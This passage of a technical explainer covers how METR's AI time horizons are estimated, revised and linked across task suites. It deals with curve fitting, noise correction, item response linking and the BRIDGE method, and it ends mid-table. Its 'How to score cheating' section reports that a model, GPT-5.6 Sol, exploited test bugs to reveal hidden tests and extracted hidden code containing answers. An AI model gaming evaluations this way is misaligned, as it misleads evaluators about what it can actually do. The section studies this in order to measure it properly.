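The 80% horizon therefore comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, not from a separate measurement. Suppose the 12-hour model improves from 37% to 45% on 30-hour tasks and stays at 66% on four-hour tasks. A curve through those two points has a 50% horizon of about 19 hours, but its 80% horizon falls from 71 to 44 minutes, although the model hasn't got worse at anything. The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which is 20 seconds on the model's original curve, but METR says measuring one would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths. No model could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

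To choose $h$ and $\beta$, METR maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\Big(s_i \ln p(t_i) + (1-s_i)\ln\big(1-p(t_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the share of runs on task $i$ that succeeded and $n_i$ is the number of tasks in its family. The suite's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can make one crossword can probably make the others, so METR reduces their weight. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

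METR calculates the error bars by repeating the fit on resampled data, 10,000 times in the original paper. Each time, it samples task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It reports the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval.

This interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. It doesn't include errors in the human times, the shape of the curve or the scoring rule, because every round uses the same ones. The fall from 14.5 to 12 hours came from a correction to the method. That correction is still necessary even though the fall is small compared with Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the interval reflects only the choice of tasks.

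### One model, several horizons

Later in March 2026, METR published a sensitivity analysis by Alexander Barry. Its main example is Opus 4.6 because it then had the longest 50% horizon. No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours, so few results show where the model's success drops off, and the analyst's choices affect the estimate more.

| Treatment of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
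|---|---|---|
| Before the correction of 3 March | about 14.5 h | – |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope shared by all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

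(The unadjusted 80% horizons and the 8 h 20 min are worked back from percentage changes in the analysis.)

The mistake METR corrected was a penalty on steep curves. The old method chose the $h$ and $\beta$ that maximized ten times the measure of fit minus $\beta^2$, which gave a slightly flatter curve than the best-fitting one. Statisticians often add such penalties to stop a fit from following noise, but METR saw no good reason to pull this slope towards zero.

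The penalty flattened the fitted curve, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results determine the height of the curve to the left of the horizon, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, if success on one-hour tasks stays at 82% and the slope drops from 0.6 to 0.56, the 50% horizon rises from 12 hours to about 14.3. For a weak model, most of the tasks are longer than the horizon, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at too short a task length. The penalty therefore widened the gap between old and new models. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

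Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR tested this by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this raised the model's success rate, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to about 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

This happens because the fit uses a logarithmic penalty. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the model succeeds on 90% of them. The average penalty is $-(0.9 \ln 0.999 + 0.1 \ln 0.001) = 0.69$, which is as bad as if the curve had predicted 50%. The best fit therefore predicts less success on easy tasks, and because the curve has only one slope, it becomes flatter everywhere. Without the failures on short tasks, the slope for Opus 4.6 rises from 0.6 to about 0.95, and predicted success on 30-hour tasks falls from 37% to 24%, although no result on a 30-hour task has changed.

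METR tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. These alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results for that family from the rest. A logistic curve with one slope for all models gave the best predictions, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

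Restricting the data to private tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers could have trained on it, deliberately or not. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10% but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%.

METR doubts that contamination explains the difference, although it looks that way. Nearly all the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of public machine-learning tasks that each count as eight hours. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on four of them, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Few tasks are that long, so these successes keep the curve high for long tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation work elsewhere.

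Other public tasks can't settle the question, since Opus 4.5 already solved all but two of them every time. It scored 0% on those two, while Opus 4.6 scored 83% on one and 0% on the other. So 7 h 11 min isn't necessarily the cleaner estimate, because the private tasks include less of the work that Opus 4.6 does best. With so few long tasks, small changes to the suite can change the estimate substantially. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to 8 or 20 hours.

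Random errors in the human times are harder to correct than a constant error because they distort the ends of the scale. According to METR's analysis, 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Suppose a researcher estimates the lengths of ten four-hour tasks with errors of that size. The highest estimate will typically be about 20 hours, and a model that solves that task will appear able to do 20-hour work. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which makes the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long.

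The same noise makes 80% horizons too short. If a five-hour task has a recorded time of 30 minutes, a model may well fail it. That counts as a failure on a short task, which flattens the fitted curve.

METR can't remove the noise, so it added more and watched what happened. The method, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), multiplies the human times by further random errors, refits the curve and repeats this at several noise levels. If $H(\lambda)$ is the average horizon after adding $\lambda$ times the existing amount of noise, the analysis fits

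$$H(\lambda) = H(0)\,e^{c\lambda}$$

and estimates the noise-free horizon by setting $\lambda = -1$. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise lengthened the 50% horizon by a little over half on average. Going the same distance in the other direction gives 7 h 38 min.

This estimate is very uncertain because it extends a trend to noise levels nobody has observed. When METR doubled the noise, the simulated horizons ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. METR thinks the true correction for leading models could be anything from zero to a 60% reduction. Capping all human times at eight hours, a simpler check, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

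The corrections also overlap. When all models share one slope, the noise adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, from about 8 h 20 min to 7 h 51 min. Applying the full 36% reduction to the shared-slope estimate would correct for much of the same problem twice.

Time horizons can also come out too short. METR leaves out the times of people who failed a task, although those attempts show that the task might take longer. On the longer tasks, often more than half of the human attempts failed, so Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in these times and suspect that they are too short. METR also averages times with the geometric mean, and says the ordinary average would be about 25% longer.

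The table shows how much reasonable choices can change the estimate, though it doesn't prove that the true horizon is below 12 hours. At a doubling time of seven months, the gap between 12 hours and 5 h 20 min equals about eight months of progress.

### Equal multiples can be unequal gains

METR's curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate on the log scale. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their re-analysis of October 2026, which found tasks of 2 and 30 minutes almost equally hard. For system $j$, their first model is

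$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability and $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be steep or flat, but it can't fall as tasks get longer. METR had also tried splines in its sensitivity analysis, but fitted one for each system, and the suite has too few tasks to estimate that many curves precisely. Nguyen and Fithian gave all 26 systems the same spline, which came out nearly straight apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

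A second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for the similarity of repeated runs. In the data, a system succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of the tasks it attempted, compared with the roughly 60% we would expect if runs were independent. We therefore learn much less from eight runs of one task than we would from eight separate tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by splitting the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four and predicting the results for the fifth. They used four measures of error and three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 comparisons. Both spline models had smaller average errors than the logistic curve with a shared slope in all 12. That logistic curve beat METR's usual method in 11.

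This is good evidence for the flat stretch but little evidence about the latest systems. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these systems' new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the spline and logistic curves nearly coincide. The analysis also assumes METR's human times are correct, so it doesn't account for the noise in them.

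Equal multiples of the horizon on METR's graph therefore need not be equal gains in ability. Suppose difficulty rises in a straight line with the natural log of task length, with a slope of 0.84, about what the shared-slope fit implies. Lengthening a system's horizon tenfold then adds $0.84 \times \ln 10 = 1.93$ to the log-odds of success on every task, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 87%. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast between 3 and 30 minutes (an invented figure), a tenfold increase across that range raises a 50% success rate only to 62%, though the two increases would look equally large on the graph.

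The graph may still be a good record of ability. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores $\alpha_j$, and these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, while their own horizons matched less well. METR's straight-line fit uses each system's results on all tasks, so it seems to capture overall ability well even where it misstates how long a task the system can do.

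One possible reason for the flat stretch is how METR times people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people often spent 25% to 75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task with longer instructions could therefore take a person longer without being harder for an AI system. Nobody has tested whether this explains the pattern. If it does, the flat stretch is specific to METR's tasks and might not appear in another suite. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than 30 hours could have other flat or steep stretches.

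### How to score cheating

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule mattered more than any of these choices. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

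| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

When the curve of success rate against task length is flat, moderate differences in success rate produce very large differences in the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten runs at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, those rates put the 50% horizon at about 4, 16 and 66 hours.

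None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task legitimately, so counting cheating as failure can make the horizon too short. Cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success, which makes the horizon too long. Counting all cheating as success measures the model's ability to pass by any means.

Leaving out the cheating runs could bias the estimate, because a model may cheat mainly on tasks that it finds hard. It also left METR without any data on several informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

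METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. (OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says that the review didn't alter its conclusions.)

Time horizons are comparable only if the rule for scoring cheating stays the same. Sol's estimated horizon is no longer than Opus 4.6's 12 hours under the standard rule, but more than 20 times as long under the most generous one. Even with a fixed rule, METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so rewriting the instructions could change the horizon.

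### A checklist for revising an estimate

1. Save the runs, human times, scoring decisions and code for every published estimate, under a version number. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a new figure comes from new data or a new formula. METR keeps the data for both editions of its task suite in a public repository.

2. Change one thing at a time. When METR replaced the software that runs its tests, it tried five models on the old tasks in both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in the old system and 78 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. METR could then attribute most of the later revisions to the new tasks and to chance.

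3. Refit the old models too, since a correction seldom moves all of them by the same factor. A new formula needs only the saved runs, but new tasks or a new harness require running the models again, and some will no longer be available. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models for the current suite. It kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and labelled them as old.

4. Compare the old and new methods on the same resampled data. Overlapping intervals don't show that two methods agree, because most of the width comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both.

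5. Publish both series, with the date and reason for each change. METR's tracker offers the first edition alongside the current one and has a dated log of corrections. A reader who relied on the old figure of 138 minutes for GPT-5 can find the new one, 214 minutes, and redo the calculation.

6. Report the horizon under each defensible way of scoring and fitting. If the results differ as much as Sol's, give all of them and leave the model out of any trend line.

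## Renewing the test tasks without breaking the series

Refitting old runs helps only while good models and better ones still score differently on the tasks. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, or has been trained on them, evaluators need to write new ones. Scores on the old and new tasks aren't automatically comparable, so a careless change can make models seem to improve when they haven't, or hide a real improvement.

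### When a test needs renewal

A test is *saturated* when models solve nearly all its tasks, so that it no longer separates the best ones. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 equally hard tasks and another solves 75. The second model's odds of success are three times as high. If both improve until the first solves 97, the second would solve 99 with the same threefold advantage in odds. The difference in ability hasn't changed, but the gap in scores has shrunk from 25 tasks to two, which luck can easily produce.

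METR's suite was close to this state in early 2026. Lee explains that, to bracket a model's ability, METR needs both easy tasks that the model solves and hard ones that it fails. But according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less.

The second edition of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the top of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times METR's estimate to 2.3 times. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the ratio was back up to 5.5, so the added long tasks were enough for about one generation of models.

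*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It may have occurred if a model does much better on public tasks than on equally hard private ones, or much better on one test than its other results predict, though neither gap is proof. Opus 4.6's success on METR's public machine-learning tasks looked like contamination, but METR's checks found no sign of memorised answers.

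*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) predicts models' scores on each test from their results on many tests. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming problems are public, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for code. Contamination could produce the same pattern, so an unexpectedly high score is a reason to inspect the tasks and the training data but doesn't identify the cause.

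Faulty tasks are more common than one might expect. When METR prepared TH1.1, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed another 53, which together make up 40% of the suite. Usually the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring program had errors. (For 13 of the changed tasks, only the human time needed correcting.)

Faulty tasks can also look like saturation. If the scoring program rejects correct answers on five of 100 tasks, a model that doesn't cheat can't score above 95, and readers may think that progress has stopped. Tasks that are easy to cheat on can instead inflate scores. A simple check is to run a known good solution and a worthless one through the scoring program, which should pass the first and fail the second.

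### Four ways to renew a test

Test maintainers can add *dated rolling questions* every month or quarter and score each model only on questions written after its training data end. This is a good defence against contamination, but a new batch may be easier or harder than the last. Suppose a new model solves 80% of the questions from January to June, which might be in its training data, and 60% of those from July to December, which can't be. An older model, whose training data end before January, solves 50% and 40%. In log-odds, the new model's success falls by 0.98 and the older model's by 0.41. The later questions are probably harder by about 0.4, and the remaining drop of about 0.6 for the new model may come from leaked questions.

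Rolling questions suit short tasks. Few organisations could write and check a batch of week-long projects every quarter.

*Private replacements* are unpublished tasks that take the place of public ones. They can stay useful for years, but outsiders can't inspect them, so faults may go uncorrected for longer. Testing a company's model through its API also sends the company the tasks, so their secrecy then depends on the company's promises about how it handles the data.

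*Adding harder tasks* is the direct remedy for saturation. The old tasks stay in the suite, so old and new models can still be compared on them. But the additions change the mix of tasks. If the new tasks all involve machine learning, the leading model's score will depend more on machine learning skill than its predecessors' scores did.

*Retirement* removes tasks that are broken or that every current model solves. After removing a broken task, the team can usually recompute old scores from the saved runs. Removing easy tasks requires more caution, because they may be the only ones that older models can solve, and without them the early part of the series can't be compared with the later part.

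A task that every model fails may be broken or just hard. The team should remove it only if a competent person's solution also fails, because removing hard tasks raises every score and brings saturation closer.

### Putting two versions on one scale

*Linking* places scores from two versions of a test on one scale by means of shared tasks or shared models. Exam boards do this when candidates in different years sit different papers, using *item response models*. In the simplest of these, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $j$ succeeds on task $i$ depends only on the model's ability $\theta_j$ minus the task's difficulty $b_i$:

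$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If it is one unit more able, it succeeds 73% of the time.

The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and analysts often set it at the average difficulty of the tasks. Two versions of a test fitted separately then have different zeros.

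Suppose three models take both versions. They score 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on the old scale and −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 on the new one. Each model scores 1.4 lower on the new scale because the new tasks are harder on average, so the analyst adds 1.4 to every new score. A later model that takes only the new version and scores 1.1 gets 2.5 on the old scale.

The analyst also needs to check the gaps between the models' scores. Here they are 0.5 on both scales, so adding a constant is enough. If the new scores had been −0.8, 0.2 and 1.2, the gaps would be twice as wide, and the analyst would have to halve each new score before adding 1.4.

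Random error in the link shifts every new score by the same amount, so testing more new models doesn't reduce it. If each model's difference has a standard error of 0.2, the average of three differences has a standard error of about 0.12. On a graph, this error would appear as a small step at the date the test changed, which a reader could easily mistake for a jump in ability.

Shared tasks can also provide the link. Suppose five tasks appear in both versions, with these difficulties:

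| Shared task | Old scale | New scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| D (leaked) | 2.0 | −1.4 | 3.4 |
| E | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The solution to task D leaked before the newer models were trained. Those models nearly always solve the task, so it looks two units easier than it is. This raises the average difference from 1.4 to 1.8 and makes every new score 0.4 too high, even for a model that never saw the leaked solution.

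With the slope of 0.84 that fitted METR's data in the previous section, an error of 0.4 from one task in five makes a time horizon 1.6 times too long. At a seven-month doubling time, that equals nearly five months of progress.

The median difference is still 1.4, so using the median instead of the average solves the problem here. But if three of the five tasks had leaked, the median would be 3.4 and the two sound tasks would look like the faulty ones. Keeping the shared tasks private makes such leaks less likely. Old models with fixed weights are a useful second link, because later leaks can't change them. If the shared models give 1.4 and the shared tasks give 1.8, the analyst knows something is wrong.

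### From 170 tasks to 228

When METR moved to TH1.1, for example, it added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, its collection of software tasks, and removed 15. The new edition has 228 tasks, of which only 102 are unchanged from the first.

METR replaced its own test software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It measured three models on all four combinations of tasks and software. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes.

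| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The effect of changing the tasks depended on the software used to run them: o3's horizon grew by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did better in Vivaria than in Inspect, by more than chance would explain. On the new tasks, the choice of software made little difference to any of the three horizons.

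The horizons of older models mostly fell, and those of newer ones rose. The horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The average change across the seven models for which METR lists both values is about −4%, so linking the old and new estimates by multiplying every horizon by one constant would have barely changed the series.

But the gaps between the models widened. A straight line through the seven pairs of values, on logarithmic scales, has a slope of 1.26, so a tenfold gap between two models in the first edition becomes roughly an 18-fold gap in the second. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the ratio of those two numbers is also 1.26. The faster growth in the second edition therefore seems to come from the change in measurement, not from newer models. That doesn't show which edition is closer to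 the truth. (The slope also depends heavily on two versions of GPT-4, and all these values predate the correction of March 2026.)

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, but it considers the larger suite an improvement worth that change. A plan fixed before anyone writes a task would make such shifts smaller. It could set the share of each kind of work and each range of task lengths.

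METR didn't re-estimate 19 models. Some were no longer available, some had been far from the best when they came out, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that gives models their tools. A hybrid series starting in 2019 combines the old values for those three with the new values for the re-estimated models. Its doubling time is 196 days, the same as before, though its points fit a straight line slightly less well.

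The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The three oldest models strongly influence the slope because they are far from the others in time, and they are the ones whose values didn't change. If the gaps also widened for GPT-3.5, its horizon would fall from about 30 seconds to about 9. They may not widen that far back, because METR didn't add any very short tasks. Still, a hybrid series mixes two scales at its early end, so the graph should mark where they meet.

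METR kept an early GPT-4 and o1-preview in the series by running them on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the models. Anyone planning a new edition should check withdrawal dates first, because a model withdrawn before it is run on the new tasks can't link the old and new editions.

### Joining many tests into one index

Linking also works with whole tests in place of single tasks. Ho and colleagues, from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, use this to compare models that never took the same test. The expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

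$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the test's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ is large when a test's tasks are about equally hard, because scores then rise from low to high over a small range of capability.

The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, after the researchers dropped models with three or fewer scores. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and test have no score. The researchers fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A weak model that took only easy tests and a strong one that took only hard tests can still go on one scale, because models in between took some of both.

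The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. For example, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions. The researchers fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These values are meaningful only relative to others on the scale, where o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

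Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the method, with a different unit, to data that Epoch keeps updating. Each update can change the scores of old models that nobody has retested, mainly because the difficulty of a new test is uncertain at first. Hardly any model does well on a new test, so most scores come from the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

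Suppose an old model scored 10% on a new test with a slope of 1.5. If the fit puts the test's difficulty at 4.0, the score implies a capability of 2.54. Later, scores from better models show that the difficulty is 3.6, so the same 10% now implies 2.14. If the old model's results on other tests imply 2.20 and the two values count equally, its estimated capability drops from 2.37 to 2.17.

That change of 0.2 is as large as the spread among the ten best models in the study, and equals more than four months of progress at the measured rate of 0.55 units a year. A graph therefore shouldn't mix scores from last year's index with scores from this year's. Every score in a series has to come from the same edition, and each edition needs a date.

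A single number for an AI model's overall capability also leaves out its strengths and weaknesses at particular kinds of work. For tests with more than 40 scores, the statistical model explains about 81% of the variation in scores. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Ho and colleagues also give a formula that converts capability scores into time horizons. They fitted it to about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest:

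$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$$

The fit is good, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. It gives about 3 hours for GPT-5, which is between METR's two values. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gives 37 minutes, while METR measured 56 minutes in the first edition and 60 in the second. But the conversion is exponential, so the result is sensitive to small errors. The drop of 0.2 in the example would halve the converted horizon.

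The conversion is riskiest above the range of the tasks, which is where people most want to use it. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. TH1.1 had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the estimate assumes that the relationship continues for longer tasks, where nobody has tested it.

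### The November 2026 suite

The full title of METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, abilities continued to grow exponentially on work that a program can check.

The article says that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot, but the original paper reported seven. Four months is close to the 131-day doubling time estimated with TH1.1 for models since 2023. Someone comparing the new suite with "the original trend" could therefore see a large speed-up or none, depending on which figure they use.

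Some of the open-ended tasks that METR added call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same article reports that models have become better at designing tests. METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. For instance, it could be competent but add nothing to the tests METR already has.

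Renewing tasks like these is harder because the scoring depends on people. METR's researchers may expect more as models improve, or become used to a certain style of answer. A submission of the same quality would then get a different score a year later, which is measurement drift. Blind rescoring would help. Scorers would rate a mix of last year's and this year's designs without knowing which were which, and any change in the old designs' scores would show how far the standard had moved. The old designs would serve the same purpose as the shared tasks used to link two versions of a test. Measuring a trend would still take many submissions, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

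Human time is also less informative for such work. Someone who designs a test in four hours might have produced a much better one in forty, whereas a programmer is finished once the bug is fixed. The task's length depends on the quality the scorer requires, so a time horizon is meaningful only if the pass mark stays fixed.

### The price of human times

METR uses estimates of human completion time for most of its long tasks. These are hard to replace with measured times because timing people quickly becomes expensive as tasks get longer.

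A team that wanted three successful attempts at each of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1 would need 744 hours of work, even if every task took only eight hours. If people fail as often as METR's testers did on long tasks, the team should expect at least twice that, or nearly 1,500 hours, which is about nine months of full-time work. For 31 tasks of one working month each, the same plan would take more than 15 years of full-time work. Many people could share the work, but each attempt would still take at least a month, and the best models' horizons may have grown noticeably by then.

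Researchers' estimates are much cheaper than measurements, but they distort the trend more than a constant error would, because they replace measurements mainly for the longest tasks. If researchers overestimate the length of those tasks by half but the times for short tasks are right, the newest models' horizons will be too long, while the older models' horizons will stay the same. The trend line will then be steeper even though progress hasn't sped up.

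### Predicting human times from model results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the cost of timing people. They use which models succeed and fail on a task to estimate roughly how long a person would need, assuming that harder tasks take people longer.

Their item response model gives each task its own slope $a_i$, so that some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others:

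$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

They fit it to results from METR's original 170 tasks and from other benchmarks together, with about half of all pairs of model and task filled in. When a model had several runs at one of METR's tasks, they count a success if at least half the runs succeeded. They then draw a straight line between the difficulties $b_i$ of METR's tasks and the logarithm of the human times $h_i$:

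$$\ln h_i = \text{slope} \times b_i + \text{intercept}$$

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26, so a new task two units harder than a typical one-hour task would get a predicted time of about five hours, without anyone timing a person on it or reading it.

The line fits METR's tasks with an $R^2$ of 0.81. At that $R^2$, the size of the prediction errors depends on how widely the tasks' lengths vary. If their standard deviation is a factor of ten, the predictions are typically off by a factor of about 2.7, which is similar to the scatter in researchers' own estimates. The errors will probably be larger on new tasks, because the line was fitted to these ones.

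Liu and colleagues use the line to convert the abilities of leading models into time horizons, and find that these double about every six months. This result is only a partly independent reproduction of METR's exponential trend, though they call it independent.

Part of the problem is in their argument that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They derive this by assuming that models' capability grows exponentially, so that the ability score $\theta$ rises steadily, and by taking from METR that time horizons also grow exponentially. If this argument were the only support for the line, using the line to confirm exponential growth would be circular. However, the fit to METR's 170 tasks supports the line directly, and nothing forces the ability scores to rise steadily from one release to the next.

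The conversion to human time still comes entirely from METR. If all of METR's human times are twice as long as they should be, so are BRIDGE's horizons. The doubling time also depends on this conversion. With a multiplier of 2.26, a horizon doubles whenever ability rises by 0.85 units. If the multiplier were 2, doubling would take a full unit, and the same models would show a doubling time of seven months instead of six. BRIDGE adds useful evidence that models also improve fairly steadily on tasks outside METR's suite, but it can't reveal an error in METR's scale.

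The straight line may also be wrong in places. On the flat stretch that Fithian found, BRIDGE would predict about the same time, perhaps 8 minutes, for a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task. That is too high for the first and too low for the second, each by a factor of about four. $R^2$ can be high despite such a flat stretch when it is calculated over tasks that range from seconds to many hours.

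Tasks can also be hard for models for reasons that have little to do with how long they take people. Time horizons are at least 40 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, so a visual task that takes a person five minutes might be as hard for a model as a software task that takes more than three hours. A line fitted to software tasks would then predict that the visual task takes a person over three hours. Contamination has the opposite effect. If models have memorised the solution to an eight-hour task, their success rate rises and BRIDGE predicts a shorter human time, although the task still takes a person eight hours.

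BRIDGE is least useful for the tasks whose human completion times cost the most to measure. When every model fails a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. Liu and colleagues excluded the Cybench security challenges that no model solved, because the difficulty estimates for them would be unreliable. A new suite needs such tasks at its upper end to last more than one generation of models, so the human times for those tasks still have to come from people.

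A fair test of BRIDGE would hide the measured human times of some METR tasks, including long ones, and have BRIDGE predict them using only models released before a certain date. If its predictions were more accurate than researchers' estimates for the same tasks, BRIDGE could replace the estimates for tasks that some models solve.

A team that wants to use it sooner can time people on a random sample of the new tasks and compare their times with the predictions. If single predictions are off by a factor of 2.7, timing ten tasks estimates the average error to within a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, and timing forty estimates it to within about 1.4. Ten tasks would be enough to detect predictions that are typically double or half the actual time, but not a smaller error that could still distort the trend.

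## Finding out whether the pace of progress has changed

When METR updated its test tasks, the trend line for models since 2023 became steeper, even though the models were the same. Progress itself can also speed up or slow down. To tell whether it has, an analyst needs to define exactly what a change of pace would look like in the data and estimate how often chance alone would produce that pattern.

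### A line with a bend in it

Let $y$ be the base-2 logarithm of a model's 50% time horizon and $t$ its release date in years. Steady exponential growth is then a straight line, $y = a + bt$, where $b$ is the number of doublings a year. A change of pace adds one term:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau) + \varepsilon$$

The date $\tau$ is the *change point*, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The extra term is zero before $\tau$, so the slope is $b$ until then and $b + c$ afterwards. If $b$ and $c$ are both 2, the doubling time falls from six months to three. The two lines meet at $\tau$, so this version allows for a change of pace but not for a sudden jump.

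An analyst who doesn't know $\tau$ tries every plausible date, fits the line by least squares each time, and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error. Suppose nine models come out six months apart, from January 2022 to January 2026. Their horizons double twice a year until January 2024 and four times a year after that, with random errors of about 25%. For one set of such errors, the search gives these results:

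| Change point | Total squared error |
|---|---|
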